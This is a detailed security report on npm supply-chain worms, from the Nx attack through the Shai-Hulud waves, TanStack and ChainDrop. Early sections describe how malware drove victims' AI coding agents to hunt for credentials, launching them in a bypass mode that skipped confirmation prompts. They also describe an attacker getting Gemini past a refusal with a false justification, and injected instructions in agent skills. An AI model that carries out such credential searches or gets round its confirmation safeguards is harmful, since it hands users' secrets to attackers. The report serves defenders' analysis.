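A false justification can still work in other settings. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an attacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini refused, but it provided useful information after the attacker claimed to be in a hacking competition. That attacker could rephrase the request after a refusal. The Nx script sent each tool one fixed request, so a refusal ended that tool's search on that machine.

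The attacker could still learn from one release to the next, because the uploaded data contained the AI tools' output. Anyone who opened the repositories could see which tools had refused and what they had replied. Wiz interprets the changes in wording as rapid experimentation. Gooding and colleagues found that some versions allowed the tools ten times as much time and output as others, perhaps because the tools had been running out of both.

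It is less clear whether the attacker made each change in response to earlier results. According to Wiz's list, a release at 12:16 am still contained the first request, 22 minutes after the attacker had published one with the second. The attacker may have been comparing the two requests, or may have prepared the two version lines separately.

### How often the AI search worked

Wiz collected leaked data from more than a thousand victims and examined each condition that the AI search depended on.

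| Condition | Wiz's finding | What the percentage refers to |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The machine has an AI tool | About 50% had at least one | Victims |
| The model accepts the request | Almost 25% refused | Interactions with Claude |
| The tool can search outside its working folder | Almost 25% failed here | Interactions with Gemini |
| The search leads to leaked files | Under 25% succeeded | "Cases", probably all victims in the sample |

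Most victims with an AI tool had Claude Code. About 15% of all victims had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q. Amazon Q uses Claude models and refused in a similar way. Gemini refused less often, but by default it was restricted to the working folder, which stopped many searches that the model had accepted.

Some of the installed tools also did not work. Some accounts had run out of credit, some had invalid credentials, and some tools had faulty MCP settings. The malware used Claude Code's bypass mode to avoid confirmation prompts, but on some machines the attack was blocked because the tool would not start in that mode until the user had accepted a one-time warning.

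The percentages in the table are shares of different totals, so multiplying them would not give a meaningful success rate. Wiz does not define "cases", but it found leaked files in 250 of them, which fits a sample of somewhat more than a thousand. If that reading is right, the search produced files for up to half of the victims who had an AI tool.

GitGuardian's count is lower. It found AI tools on 33% of compromised systems. The tools wrote the requested list on only 95 of the 366 systems where the malware targeted them, which is 26%, or about 9% of all the systems GitGuardian examined. GitGuardian attributes much of the failure to refusals, and some tools replied that the request looked like credential theft. The two companies collected their data separately and may have recognised AI tools differently, but neither company explains the gap. Their results put the success rate on machines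 with an AI tool somewhere between a quarter and a half.

Even a successful search often found nothing of value. Many tools searched only the folder where Nx was installed, and the script then uploaded the same 14 or 15 harmless Nx files each time. Wiz counted fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in the more than 20,000 files leaked through the AI search. The whole attack leaked more than 2,000 verified secrets, so the AI search contributed at most about one in 20.

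Most of those secrets were keys for AI services such as OpenAI and Anthropic or for cloud platforms such as Amazon's and Microsoft's. A single cloud key can be worth more to an attacker than many expired tokens. Wiz found no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, even though the first request had focused on wallets.

GitGuardian suggests that the models' refusals may be a valuable, if unintended, security measure. The refusals kept some files off the attacker's lists, but an attacker with a thousand victims can tolerate many refusals. The rest of the script also took the GitHub token whether or not the model complied. Wiz points out that refusals are unpredictable, because the same model can accept a request on one machine and reject it on another.

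### What newer models might change

These figures describe the models and tools of August 2025. No comparable count seems to exist for a later attack, so it is hard to say whether refusals have since become more or less common.

The Nx malware presented its request directly, as if the user had typed it. Forever Security's more recent tests used instructions that looked like part of a project, so they measured something different. A model could get better at recognising suspicious direct requests and still fail to detect planted instructions, or the reverse.

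There is some evidence that attackers have since got more out of AI tools. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports on a cloud compromise in which attackers used an AI coding chatbot and stole credentials en masse in less than six hours. But we cannot infer from one successful attack how many others failed, or how a victim's own AI tool would respond to malware.

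AI tools that accepted the Nx malware's request often searched the wrong folder or returned useless files. This was the weakest part of the search, but arguably the easiest to improve, because a more capable model would probably make fewer such mistakes. Changes to the tools' default settings, such as Claude Code's move to auto mode, may protect users less than they seem to, because the malware selected bypass mode itself.

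### Why an attacker might still use an AI tool

Given these results, the attacker could have left out the AI search and lost little. Wiz nevertheless sees flexibility and a better chance of avoiding detection as possible advantages.

In the AIShellJack tests, a general instruction was also enough to start a search of an unfamiliar machine. A conventional credential stealer, by contrast, misses passwords in files its author did not anticipate.

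Using an AI tool can also help malware avoid detection, because the install script does not need a long list of credential locations that security software could recognise. The attacker needs no AI account or server, because the victim's own subscription pays for the search. PROMPTSTEAL, another malware family that Google describes, instead generated its commands through an online AI service, probably with stolen access tokens.

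The Nx attacker did not make full use of this. The install script contained the request as readable text, and the first version included the sort of file list that a scanner could search for. Socket's scanner flagged the releases shortly after publication, according to Gooding and colleagues, who work at Socket. A more careful attack using this method might be harder to detect, but this case does not demonstrate that.

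The AI search was less reliable than ordinary code, which needs the right file to exist and permission to read it. The AI search also needed an installed tool, a working account, a model that did not refuse the request, access beyond the current folder and a sensible choice of files by the model. It also left extra traces, including the list of files and the AI tool's own session record (see "Behaviour that indicates a compromise").

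The Nx script used ordinary code to collect the most valuable credentials and AI tools to look for any others, so the attacker lost almost nothing if the AI search failed.

### The tokens stayed valid

GitHub disabled the repositories containing the stolen data at about 9 am UTC on 27 August. By then they had been public for around eight hours, long enough for the attacker and anyone else to download them. The malware had encoded the data, but decoding it required no key.

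Most of the leaked GitHub tokens kept working after the repositories containing them were disabled. Wiz found that almost 90% still worked the next morning, more than 24 hours later. Almost 80% still worked on the evening of 29 August. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, and by the evening of 30 August only about 5% remained valid.

The leaked npm tokens stayed valid longer. More than 40% of them, almost 100 tokens, still worked when Wiz published its analysis after the last wave on 31 August. Each might have let an attacker publish another developer's packages.

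Many victims probably did not know they had anything to revoke. The malware created the repositories in personal GitHub accounts, which an employer's security team usually cannot monitor. The Nx team left warnings in the repositories, but these often did not reach the affected organisations. When GitHub removed the repositories, it protected the data from new visitors but also removed the most obvious sign of the theft. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations, and most said this was the first they had heard of their involvement.

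According to the Nx advisory, users had to revoke the GitHub command-line program's access in their GitHub settings to cancel its old token, then log in again to get a new one. Removing Nx, or logging in again without first revoking access, did not cancel the old token.

### Private repositories made public

A second wave began around 4 pm UTC on 28 August, about 31 hours after GitHub disabled the first repositories. An attacker used the leaked GitHub tokens to rename victims' private repositories and make them public. Wiz's evidence suggests one automated script did most of this in about ten hours.

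Wiz counted more than 6,700 exposed repositories from at least 480 accounts, and two thirds of those accounts belonged to organisations. One organisation had over 700 repositories exposed. A developer's token often gives access to their employer's code as well as their own, so one infected laptop could expose a whole company's code.

GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories and found 82,901 secrets in 2,399 of them. Of those secrets, 11,168 were still valid. The two companies' totals differ by thousands, and neither company explains why. By GitGuardian's figures, the second wave exposed about ten times as many valid secrets as the first, which exposed just over 1,100. The second wave used GitHub tokens that ordinary code had collected, so it did not need an AI tool.

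Kurmi reports that attackers also copied some organisations' repositories into compromised user accounts. An organisation that made its original repository private again could therefore still have a copy exposed elsewhere.

In a smaller third wave on the evening of 31 August, two compromised accounts published more than 500 repositories, all belonging to a single organisation. GitHub had already revoked most of the stolen tokens, so the attacker may have used one of the few that remained valid, or code downloaded earlier. Wiz does not say which the attacker used.

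### UNC6426: from a developer's token to a cloud takeover

One victim, whose name is not public, also lost control of its cloud systems. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, investigated the case in 2025, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes it. The Hacker News (2026) covered the report in March 2026.

The attack started when an employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension. The extension fetched the malicious Nx release, and QUIETVAULT stole the employee's GitHub token and uploaded it to a public repository. QUIETVAULT also used the third version of the request to make an AI tool on the machine search for files. The GitHub token was enough for the attack to continue, and Google does not report that the attackers later used anything found in this search.

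Someone used the token to access the company's GitHub environment later the same day. Two days after the infection, a group that Google calls UNC6426 began to explore that environment. The group used Nord Stream, a tool that extracts secrets from build pipelines by running malicious jobs in them, and obtained the credentials of a GitHub service account (an account for automated processes rather than a person).

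The company's pipelines could deploy software to Amazon's cloud with temporary credentials obtained through OpenID Connect, the standard behind trusted publishing. On the third day, UNC6426 used the service account to request those credentials for itself. There was no permanent key to steal, but the attackers did not need one because they could act as a pipeline that Amazon's cloud was configured to trust.

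That pipeline was allowed to create new roles, which are sets of permissions in the cloud account, and UNC6426 used it to create one with full administrator rights. The attackers went from the stolen GitHub token to control of the cloud account in less than 72 hours. If the pipeline's own role had been more limited, they might still have reached the cloud account but would have found it much harder to take over.

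UNC6426 then opened files in the company's cloud storage, decrypted application keys, and shut down production servers and databases. It also renamed all of the company's internal GitHub repositories and made them public. The company noticed the activity three days after the infection and removed the attackers' access.

Google treats the group that created the malicious Nx releases as unknown and does not identify it as UNC6426. The stolen tokens had been public for hours, so another group could have picked one up. The new repository names followed the second wave's pattern, which suggests a connection with whoever was behind that wave, but a different attacker could have copied the pattern.

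## Which credentials are taken and how they leave the machine

The ordinary code in the malicious Nx releases took a GitHub token, npm's settings file and the environment variables. Later malware collects many more kinds of credential. As The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) points out, attackers can take whatever credentials they find and work out later what each one opens.

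### What the credentials open

A thief with a GitHub token can read private repositories, which often contain further secrets, or change them. In November 2026, an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to push a credential stealer into tens of thousands of repositories. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review*, the malware ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent out pipeline secrets and cloud credentials. The security company Aikido found the campaign and named it wfx-loot. Aikido's figures suggest that the malware never ran in most of the repositories, so write access alone did not give the attacker every pipeline's secrets.

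A publishing credential opens the machines of everyone who installs the package, which is how the worms spread.

Cloud credentials often give access to more credentials. OpenSourceMalware gives the example of Amazon's Secrets Manager, where companies keep the passwords and keys that their applications use. A thief with the right Amazon role can read them. Likewise, a token for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines, can expose the secrets of a whole group of applications. An investigator who lists only the files on the infected laptop will therefore underestimate the loss.

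In one intrusion on a Mac, the attacker ran commands through the ChatGPT desktop application, read an internal document about the company's infrastructure and then opened the user's password store, which holds saved logins. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) reports the case, citing research by the security company Elastic. The attacker already had access to the machine, so the case does not point to a flaw in the application.

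The key to a cryptocurrency wallet lets a thief take the money directly. Nobody can revoke such a key, so the owner's only defence is to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it.

### Why attackers want AI keys and AI tool settings

A stolen AI service key lets the thief use a language model at the owner's expense or sell that access to others, a practice known as LLMjacking. A website gives the browser a session token after a login, and a thief who steals the token can use the account without entering the password or second factor.

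Okta, a company that manages logins for other organisations, looked for both in data from infostealers, general-purpose malware that collects saved passwords and tokens. The data, which appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026, came from 5,871 infected machines. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that Okta found 44,791 different JSON web tokens, a common form of login token, and linked 555 of them to AI services. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted tokens, most of them from OpenAI. A thief cannot read an encrypted token but can still present it to the website. Across both kinds, 1,843 tokens had not expired on the day the data was released.

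By contrast, Okta found only 24 working keys for AI services. This is unsurprising because most people who use an AI service through a website never create a key. Developers do create them, and Wiz found working AI keys among the secrets that the Nx attack exposed.

Attackers can plant hooks in the settings of AI tools, as described earlier, but the settings can also contain keys, such as those for the services that an MCP server connects to. Straiker, a security company, describes an infostealer that spreads through fake download pages for Claude Code and other developer tools. Straiker claims it is the first built specifically to steal keys from AI coding assistants such as Cline and Continue. Other malware now has the same targets.

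An AI key may also help an attacker control a machine. In a laboratory test, researchers at the security company Darktrace directed Claude Code remotely through a feature of Anthropic's platform that stores an agent's memory, according to Help Net Security. With this method, the attacker's instructions travel through a service that the developer's machine contacts anyway.

### How malware collects credentials without AI

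Attackers can collect credentials without an AI tool, using methods that look in different places. Shai-Hulud 2.0, an npm worm from November 2025, combined several of these methods. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) describes a search of known files, a secret scanner and requests to cloud services. Attackers in the TanStack compromise of May 2026 also read the memory of a build machine.

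| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Fixed list of file locations | Credentials that common programs save in their usual places | Files with unusual names or locations, and programs that the list omits |
| Secret scanner | Keys in a recognisable format, in any file it can read | Passwords without a fixed format, and anything in an encrypted store |
| Cloud metadata service | Temporary credentials of the cloud machine where the malware runs | Credentials on laptops, and anything outside that machine's permissions |
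| Memory of a build machine | Secrets and short-lived tokens that the current job has loaded | Secrets that the job does not use |

A fixed list is quick because the malware only has to check whether each file exists and copy it. A scanner reads far more files, which takes longer and gives monitoring software more activity to detect. But many providers start their keys with fixed letters, so a scanner can recognise a key even in a file that no attacker would have thought to list. Shai-Hulud 2.0 downloaded TruffleHog, an open-source scanner that defenders use to find exposed keys. Okta also used TruffleHog to look for working AI keys in the infostealer data. An AI tool could in principle find passwords that neither method catches, though in the Nx attack it found little.

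A cloud provider's metadata service gives programs running on its machines temporary credentials, so that nobody has to store a lasting key there. Malware on the same machine can request those credentials too. Shai-Hulud 2.0 did this on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, then retrieved secrets from their secret stores. Those secrets may never have been on the infected machine.

At TanStack, the attackers took a token from the memory of the runner, the program that runs a pipeline's jobs. The Hacker News reports that this was the OpenID Connect token that identifies a pipeline to other services. TanStack says the attackers stole no npm token, so scanning the disk for publishing credentials would not have found the token they used.

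### Where the number 469 comes from

GitGuardian (2026) published the original count in August, and The Hacker News reported it on 3 September. The count covers a version of Mini Shai-Hulud that began to spread on 4 August through keyv, a widely used npm library for storing data. GitGuardian counted the file locations written into the part of the malware that searches the disk and compared them with the source code that TeamPCP released in May.

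| Operating system | Version made public in May 2026 | Version of August 2026 |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Linux | 89 | 290 |
| Windows | 12 | 50 |
| macOS | 88 | 129 |
| Total | 189 | 469 |

The total of 469 locations combines separate lists for Linux, Windows and Mac, and the malware searches only 129 of them on a Mac. The total can also count a program three times if it stores its key in a different place on each system. GitGuardian says the new Windows and Mac entries mostly repeat what the earlier Linux list already covered, so the 201 new Linux entries are a better sign of growth. The new targets include settings for AI agents such as Cursor and Codex, pipeline software such as Jenkins, cloud providers such as Hetzner, and more cryptocurrency wallets.

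The count is too low in other respects. The earlier version searched only the current user's home folder, but the new one tries to search every user's home folder on a Linux machine if it has the necessary rights, so one location on the list can yield several files. The count also omits everything the malware collects from environment variables, build pipelines, Amazon's cloud, Kubernetes and HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets.

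Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) analysed the same file, which it calls CHAINDROP, and counted "over 300 unique patterns". Elastic may have counted each entry once even if it appears on several lists, but neither company explains the difference. StepSecurity had earlier found more than 100 file locations in the May malware, according to VPN Central's *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals Developer Secrets*. The figures of 100 and 189 both describe malware from May, so 100, 189 and 469 should not be read as a three-point trend. Only GitGuardian's two totals compare different versions by the same method. GitGuardian sells software that finds credentials on developers' machines, so it has an interest in the result, but other researchers with the two versions can repeat the count.

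### Credentials that leak through agent skills

Some credentials leak without malware on the machine. Some developers publish skills for AI assistants that still contain their own keys, and other skills expose their users' keys.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how common this is. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of the 170,226 on the large public marketplace SkillsMP as of 12 February 2026, and searched the code and written instructions for credential-related terms and key formats. They then checked whether a skill's code passed a credential to something that could expose it, such as a log or a network request, and whether its instructions told the assistant to handle credentials in a risky way. This left 3,156 candidates.

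The researchers ran each candidate skill with Claude Code in an isolated container, three times on its normal task and three times with hostile instructions hidden in the content it processed. They supplied fake credentials with unique markers so they could trace where each one went. They found at least one suspicious sign in 1,427 skills. Three of the researchers then reviewed these skills by hand and compared each one's behaviour with its documentation.

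In the sample, 520 skills (3.1%) had confirmed leaks. Of these, 437 leaked through carelessness and 83 were malicious. If the sample is representative, the whole marketplace contained about 5,200 skills with leaks. The true number could be higher, because the first search excluded any skill that used none of the expected terms.

The most common fault, found in 352 skills, was output that exposed a credential, usually a debugging message that the developer had forgotten to remove. In an ordinary program, that message might only appear on the user's own screen. An AI tool passes it to the model, so the credential becomes part of the conversation, and Claude Code also saves it in the session file. An attacker would still have to read the file or trick the model into revealing the credential. The risk was more direct in 68 skills, which sent credentials to an attacker's server.

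The study reports that 89.6% of the affected skills leak credentials during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with its own test results. Of the 520 skills, 237 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs, and the study classified them as vulnerable because they leaked when processing hostile text. These skills still put their users at risk, but mostly during an attack.

Developers had written credentials directly into the files of 107 skills, including some of those 352. AI tools such as Copilot or Claude appeared in the project history of about 72% of the 107, and Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread the practice. Testing that would require the same figure for skills without hardcoded credentials.

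After the researchers reported the problem, most developers removed the credentials from their skills, but the credentials remained in more than 50 copies that other people had made of the repositories. A developer who has published a key therefore has to revoke it as well as delete it.

### How the stolen data leaves

Malware can often send data out through the victim's own accounts and ordinary internet services, and each route leaves a trace in a different place.

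| Route | Where a defender can look | What the trace may not show |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Repository in a victim's account | The account's list of repositories, and public records of GitHub activity | Whose data it is, if the malware used another victim's account |
| Web endpoint | Firewall or proxy logs, which record the destination, the time and often the amount of data | The contents, if the connection is encrypted |
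| Messaging network | The same logs, which show a connection to a genuine service | Whether a person or malware sent the data |
| DNS | Logs of the servers that answer address lookups | Which program made the lookup |

A GitHub repository is free for the attacker to run, and a connection to GitHub looks normal on a developer's machine. But outsiders can easily find the repository. When attackers infected four npm packages for SAP developers in April 2026, Snyk's *A Mini Shai-Hulud Has Appeared* (2026) reported that the attackers' repositories were appearing in GitHub's public search in real time.

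Using a public archive of GitHub events, Datadog Security Labs found that Shai-Hulud 2.0 had created more than 14,000 repositories in the accounts of over 500 users by 25 November 2025. There were probably more victims than accounts. If the worm found no GitHub token on a machine, it searched GitHub for another victim's stolen data, took a token from it and uploaded the new data to that victim's account. A developer who finds no strange repository in their own account may therefore still be a victim.

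CHAINDROP used a repository only as a last resort. It first tried to send the data to a web endpoint, whose address it looked up in a contract on the public Ethereum blockchain. The attacker could update the contract to point to a new server without changing the malware, so blocking the known addresses would work only until the next move. If the lookup failed, the malware searched GitHub for a signed message with a replacement address. Most successful thefts may therefore have left no repository, so counting repositories is less useful for this wave than for Shai-Hulud 2.0.

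CHAINDROP also encrypted the data so that only the attacker could read it. Unlike the Nx malware's simple encoding, this keeps other thieves out, and it also prevents victims from opening the upload to see what they lost. The GitHub token had less protection, and Elastic Security Labs found it in a commit message (the note that accompanies a change to a repository), next to a threat meant to discourage developers from revoking it.

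Messaging networks give attackers a destination that companies may hesitate to block. The Mini Shai-Hulud malware of May 2026 sent data through the servers of Session, a privacy-focused messenger. According to The Hacker News, it also had two other channels, GitHub repositories and a web domain with a name similar to TanStack's, so blocking Session alone would not have stopped the theft. SC Media describes a general infostealer that can send its data to Discord or Telegram, so attackers who use it don't need to run a server. A connection to Session stands out in a company where nobody uses it, but to spot theft through Discord where everyone uses it, a defender needs a log that names the program behind the connection.

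DNS translates names such as "example.com" into network addresses. Malware can send small pieces of stolen data to an attacker's server by putting them in the names it looks up. This is slow, so it suits a single token better than a folder of files. It also tends to leave many long, random-looking names under one domain in the logs. DNS also helps reveal the other routes, because a program usually looks up a web address before connecting to it. Elastic Security Labs recommends searching for lookups of Ethereum services by Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. CHAINDROP downloads Bun if it is missing. Such lookups may be harmless if the developer works on blockchain software.

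Stolen data could also leave through Anthropic's file service. Darktrace extracted a one-gigabyte file this way in a laboratory test. In a network log, the transfer would appear as a large upload to a company whose servers Claude Code contacts all day.

### The time from theft to use

Elastic found that attackers logged in with stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection in 27 confirmed infostealer cases on its customers' computers, Help Net Security reports. The research covers April to September 2026, according to DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software*. Twelve of the infections began with a fake verification page that persuaded the user to copy and run a command.

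These were general infostealers, so the figure does not measure how quickly attackers use credentials stolen through infected packages. The 27 cases behind the average could also vary widely. A package worm may be much faster, because the same program that steals a publishing credential can use it immediately. In the Nx case, however, the mass exposure of private repositories began more than 40 hours after the first malicious release.

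The eight-minute figure is still useful for planning a response. A security team that receives an alert, confirms it and revokes the credentials within half an hour has acted quickly, but the attacker may already have logged in. The SANS Internet Storm Center therefore recommends that victims of the keyv wave search for anything the attacker did in their name, such as new repositories, unexpected package releases and credential use in cloud logs. It also advises rebuilding affected build machines, because a list of known malicious files may not include everything the malware left behind.

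## How one stolen credential infects many packages

A supply-chain worm immediately tests each publishing credential it steals and uses any that work to release infected versions of the victim's packages. Some people who install those releases also publish packages, and the worm repeats the process on their machines.

### The worm's cycle

The cycle starts when a developer or a build pipeline installs an infected package. The package's install script runs the worm, which collects credentials and searches them for an npm token. The worm checks with the registry that the token works, identifies its owner, and gets a list of the packages that the owner can publish. For each package, it downloads the latest version, adds its own files and an install script, raises the version number and publishes the result. Installing one of these new versions starts the cycle again.

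The higher version number matters because many projects accept any compatible newer release. The worm usually raises it by the smallest possible step. But in May 2026, attackers moved one package in the AntV family of charting libraries from version 2.2.0 to 2.4.0, which made the infected release the newest in its series. An infected package's original code usually still works, so developers may see nothing wrong.

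Datadog Security Labs found that the November 2025 worm made each new copy from its own file. It could spread without contacting a server owned by the attacker, so defenders could not stop it by taking such a server offline.

Two-factor authentication on a maintainer's account does not always stop the spread, because maintainers can exempt a token from it so that a pipeline can publish without anyone entering a code. According to Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, the April 2026 worm looked for tokens with this exemption before it tried to publish.

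Many developers have no publishing credential but do have a GitHub token, which the worm can use to find one. Unit 42 describes how the worm searched for repositories that the victim could change and that had pipeline secrets. It added a temporary pipeline job that wrote out those secrets, then downloaded them and deleted the branch and the run record. If the secrets included an npm token, the worm could use it to keep spreading. A developer who has never published a package can therefore pass the infection on through an employer's repository.

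The worm can also use write access to a repository to add its own files, including start-up hooks for AI tools. Datadog Security Labs found code for infecting both repository branches and packages in the version of the worm that became public in May 2026.

### Shai-Hulud and version 2.0

The first wave appeared on 15 September 2025, about three weeks after the Nx attack. The malware put stolen data in public repositories named "Shai-Hulud", after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*, and became known by that name. Datadog puts the number of infected packages in the hundreds.

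Wiz believes that GitHub tokens stolen in the Nx attack led to this wave, because several known Nx victims owned packages among the first infected, but it does not trace a particular token. GitHub had revoked most of the leaked tokens by the end of August, so the attackers may have acted before then, or used other secrets they found in the exposed private repositories.

Shai-Hulud 2.0 followed on 24 November 2025 and infected 796 packages in 1,092 versions, by Datadog's count. Its install script ran before the rest of the installation instead of after it. The worm could infect up to 100 packages per victim. CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack* describes this as five times the scale of the September attack, which implies an earlier limit of about 20. The higher limit makes maintainers with more than about 20 packages more valuable to the attacker.

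This wave probably had several starting points. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido traced it to a malicious change in a repository belonging to AsyncAPI, a project for describing software interfaces. Datadog also found a suspicious pull request there and possible flaws in the project's pipelines. PostHog, an analytics software company, later said that attackers had obtained its npm token through a separate malicious change.

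Aikido noticed the attack at about 3:16 am UTC, when infected versions of 37 AsyncAPI packages were beginning to spread. By then, the worm may already have been running on other publishers' machines, where it could continue without the original packages. Datadog saw the last infected release at 6 pm, almost 15 hours later.

Hackread's *19,000 Repos Hit* reports 26,300 exposed repositories in its text, while Datadog reports 14,000. The worm kept creating repositories, so much of the difference may be due to when each count was made.

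### Mini Shai-Hulud in April 2026

On 22 April 2026, an infected release of Bitwarden's command-line password manager appeared on npm. It was available for 93 minutes before Bitwarden contained it. Bitwarden found no evidence that the attackers had accessed users' stored passwords, according to Unit 42.

A week later, attackers infected four packages for building SAP business applications, with about 570,000 weekly downloads combined. The name Mini Shai-Hulud comes from this attack. StepSecurity counts it as the third wave, but the malware in the Bitwarden release already carried the label "The Third Coming". Dates therefore identify the waves more reliably than numbers.

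Unit 42 attributes both attacks to the same developers or at least the same toolset. The two programs hid their text with the same unusual cipher and used the same method to pass stolen tokens through public GitHub messages.

### TanStack: 84 malicious releases without a stolen npm token

TanStack makes open-source libraries for web applications. One of them, for moving between an application's pages, has over 12.7 million weekly downloads. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) explains that the attacker combined three weaknesses, none of which would have been enough alone.

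The attack began with a pull request. TanStack had an automated check that built and ran the code in each pull request to measure how the change affected the size of its packages. Like the check that exposed Nx, it ran in the repository's own trusted context, even when the pull request came from a stranger. TanStack's ordinary tests required a maintainer's approval, which never came, but the size check ran without it.

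The attacker used this check to plant files in the pipeline's cache, which stores downloaded packages for reuse. The check's author had tried to restrict strangers' code to read-only access, but on GitHub that restriction does not prevent writing to the cache. The release pipeline used the same cache, so the attacker stored 1.1 gigabytes of altered files there under the name that pipeline would look up. Two minutes later, the attacker removed all changes from the pull request, which left it looking empty, then closed it and deleted its branch.

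The files stayed in the cache for almost eight hours. At 7:15 pm UTC, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release pipeline. The pipeline loaded and ran the altered files. These files took the pipeline's identity token from memory, exchanged it for publishing credentials and uploaded the infected packages directly to npm. A minute later, the maintainer accepted another fix, which started the pipeline again and released the second set of versions.

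Both runs failed, and the pipeline never reached its own publishing step. Linsley considers this lucky. The attacker's code had broken the tests, which made the attack easier to notice, and a more careful attacker might have gone undetected for hours longer.

TanStack had no alert for unexpected releases. An outside researcher reported the attack at about 7:50 pm, half an hour after the first set of malicious releases and 24 minutes after the second. The postmortem also gives the delay as 20 minutes, which does not quite match its timeline. The researcher's first list contained 14 of the 42 packages, and TanStack established the full extent of the attack at about 9 pm.

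The TanStack team could withdraw almost none of the releases itself, because npm does not let maintainers remove a version if other packages depend on it. The team could mark the versions as deprecated, which warns users but still lets them install the package, and ask npm to remove them. According to Linsley, having to ask npm adds hours during which people can still install the malware.

Meanwhile, the worm spread to other publishers. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had found 373 infected versions of 169 npm packages, including the 42 from TanStack. The automation company UiPath accounted for 57. The worm also reached the search software OpenSearch, some packages on PyPI, and Mistral AI, which traced its part of the attack to an affected developer's device. OX Security counted over 170 packages across both registries, as quoted by The Hacker News.

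Unit 42 found that the infected packages from UiPath, Mistral AI and OpenSearch used an ordinary install script. The attacker needed the complicated route through the cache only to get started.

### Why the provenance was true and the packages malicious

The malicious TanStack releases had valid provenance attestations. StepSecurity describes the worm as the first on npm known to have produced them. A developer who checked the attestations before installing the packages would have found nothing wrong.

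Each attestation correctly recorded that the package was built in TanStack's release pipeline from the main branch of TanStack's repository. A genuine maintainer had started the pipeline, and the attacker's code ran inside it. But the pipeline also loaded files from its cache, and the attestation provided no evidence that those files were safe.

Trusted publishing failed for a similar reason. The registry checks which pipeline a request for a publishing credential comes from, but any program in that pipeline's job may be able to send one. Npm's check therefore could not distinguish malware in the build from the intended publishing step. Linsley notes that nobody reviews individual releases once a maintainer has set up trusted publishing.

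Researchers disagree about what TanStack had configured npm to trust. Unit 42 and the security company Endor Labs report that npm trusted the whole repository instead of one workflow (the file of instructions for a pipeline) on a protected branch. Endor Labs also describes a run started by the attacker's own commit, which a narrower setting might have blocked. But according to Linsley, npm trusted the release workflow on the main branch, and the malicious releases came from two runs of that workflow. If he is right, a narrower setting would not have stopped the attack.

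With trusted publishing, the attacker still did not get a lasting npm token, so the malware could publish TanStack's packages only when the release pipeline ran. This was an improvement over the Nx attack, but it did not protect anyone who installed the packages that evening.

Other worms have adopted the same technique. Phoenix Security describes one called IronWorm, which checks whether it is running in a pipeline that uses trusted publishing and, if so, exchanges the pipeline's identity for a publishing credential.

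### After the source code became public

On the evening of 12 May 2026, the source code of Mini Shai-Hulud appeared in public GitHub repositories. The copies on GitHub soon disappeared, but other attackers had time to download the code. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* points out that nobody can be certain the published code is identical to the program that infected TanStack. Since the code became public, similarities between the code used in two attacks have been weak evidence that the same group is behind both.

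One week later, attackers took over an AntV maintainer's npm account and published 639 infected versions of 323 packages in about an hour. Unit 42 calls this the largest hourly package count of any Shai-Hulud wave. The count shows how much one account could publish, but it is weak evidence of how well the worm spread between publishers.

On 1 June, attackers infected at least 32 Red Hat packages. They had taken over an employee's GitHub account and used it to add malicious code without review. Red Hat's own pipelines then built and published the packages, again with valid provenance.

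ChainDrop, the August 2026 wave, began with the GitHub account of the developer who maintains keyv and a similar library, Cacheable. Unit 42 counted over 400 infected packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that Aikido found at least 868 packages in 1,381 versions, so the figure in the headline is the number of versions, not packages. Neither company explains why their package counts differ, though the worm was still spreading when researchers began to publish them.

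ChainDrop mostly used stolen npm tokens, but it also contained code to publish through trusted publishing for one project, OpenSearch's JavaScript library. In that project's release pipeline, the worm would obtain a publishing credential, add a harmless-looking dependency instead of an install script, and create a signed attestation for the release. A scanner that looks only for new install scripts could miss such a release.

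Unit 42 did not see this route in use. Akamai found a similar check for the same OpenSearch library in the code that became public in May, so ChainDrop's developers may have inherited the check. Akamai calls the signature forged, but Unit 42 stresses that it is not, because the project's real pipeline identity would sign it.

In October 2026, attackers infected one release of the npm package for Tensorlake, a cloud service for running applications. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that someone added malicious files to the project's main branch under a maintainer's name at 1:20 am UTC on 7 October. The project's own pipeline published them a day later, so checking changes to the repository could have found the files before any npm user received them.

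A maintainer can also publish an infected package by hand without knowing it. During the Megalodon campaign of May 2026, attackers altered the repository of Tiledesk, a customer service platform. The maintainer then released seven infected versions over three days from his usual npm account. TechRadar's *GitHub hit with another major attack* quotes the security company SafeDep, which found that the attackers had never accessed that account.

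### wfx-loot: thousands of repositories, few packages

The wfx-loot campaign of November 2026 also used stolen credentials to reach new projects, but there is no sign that the malware copied itself from package to package. The attacker controlled the spread through thousands of hijacked GitHub accounts.

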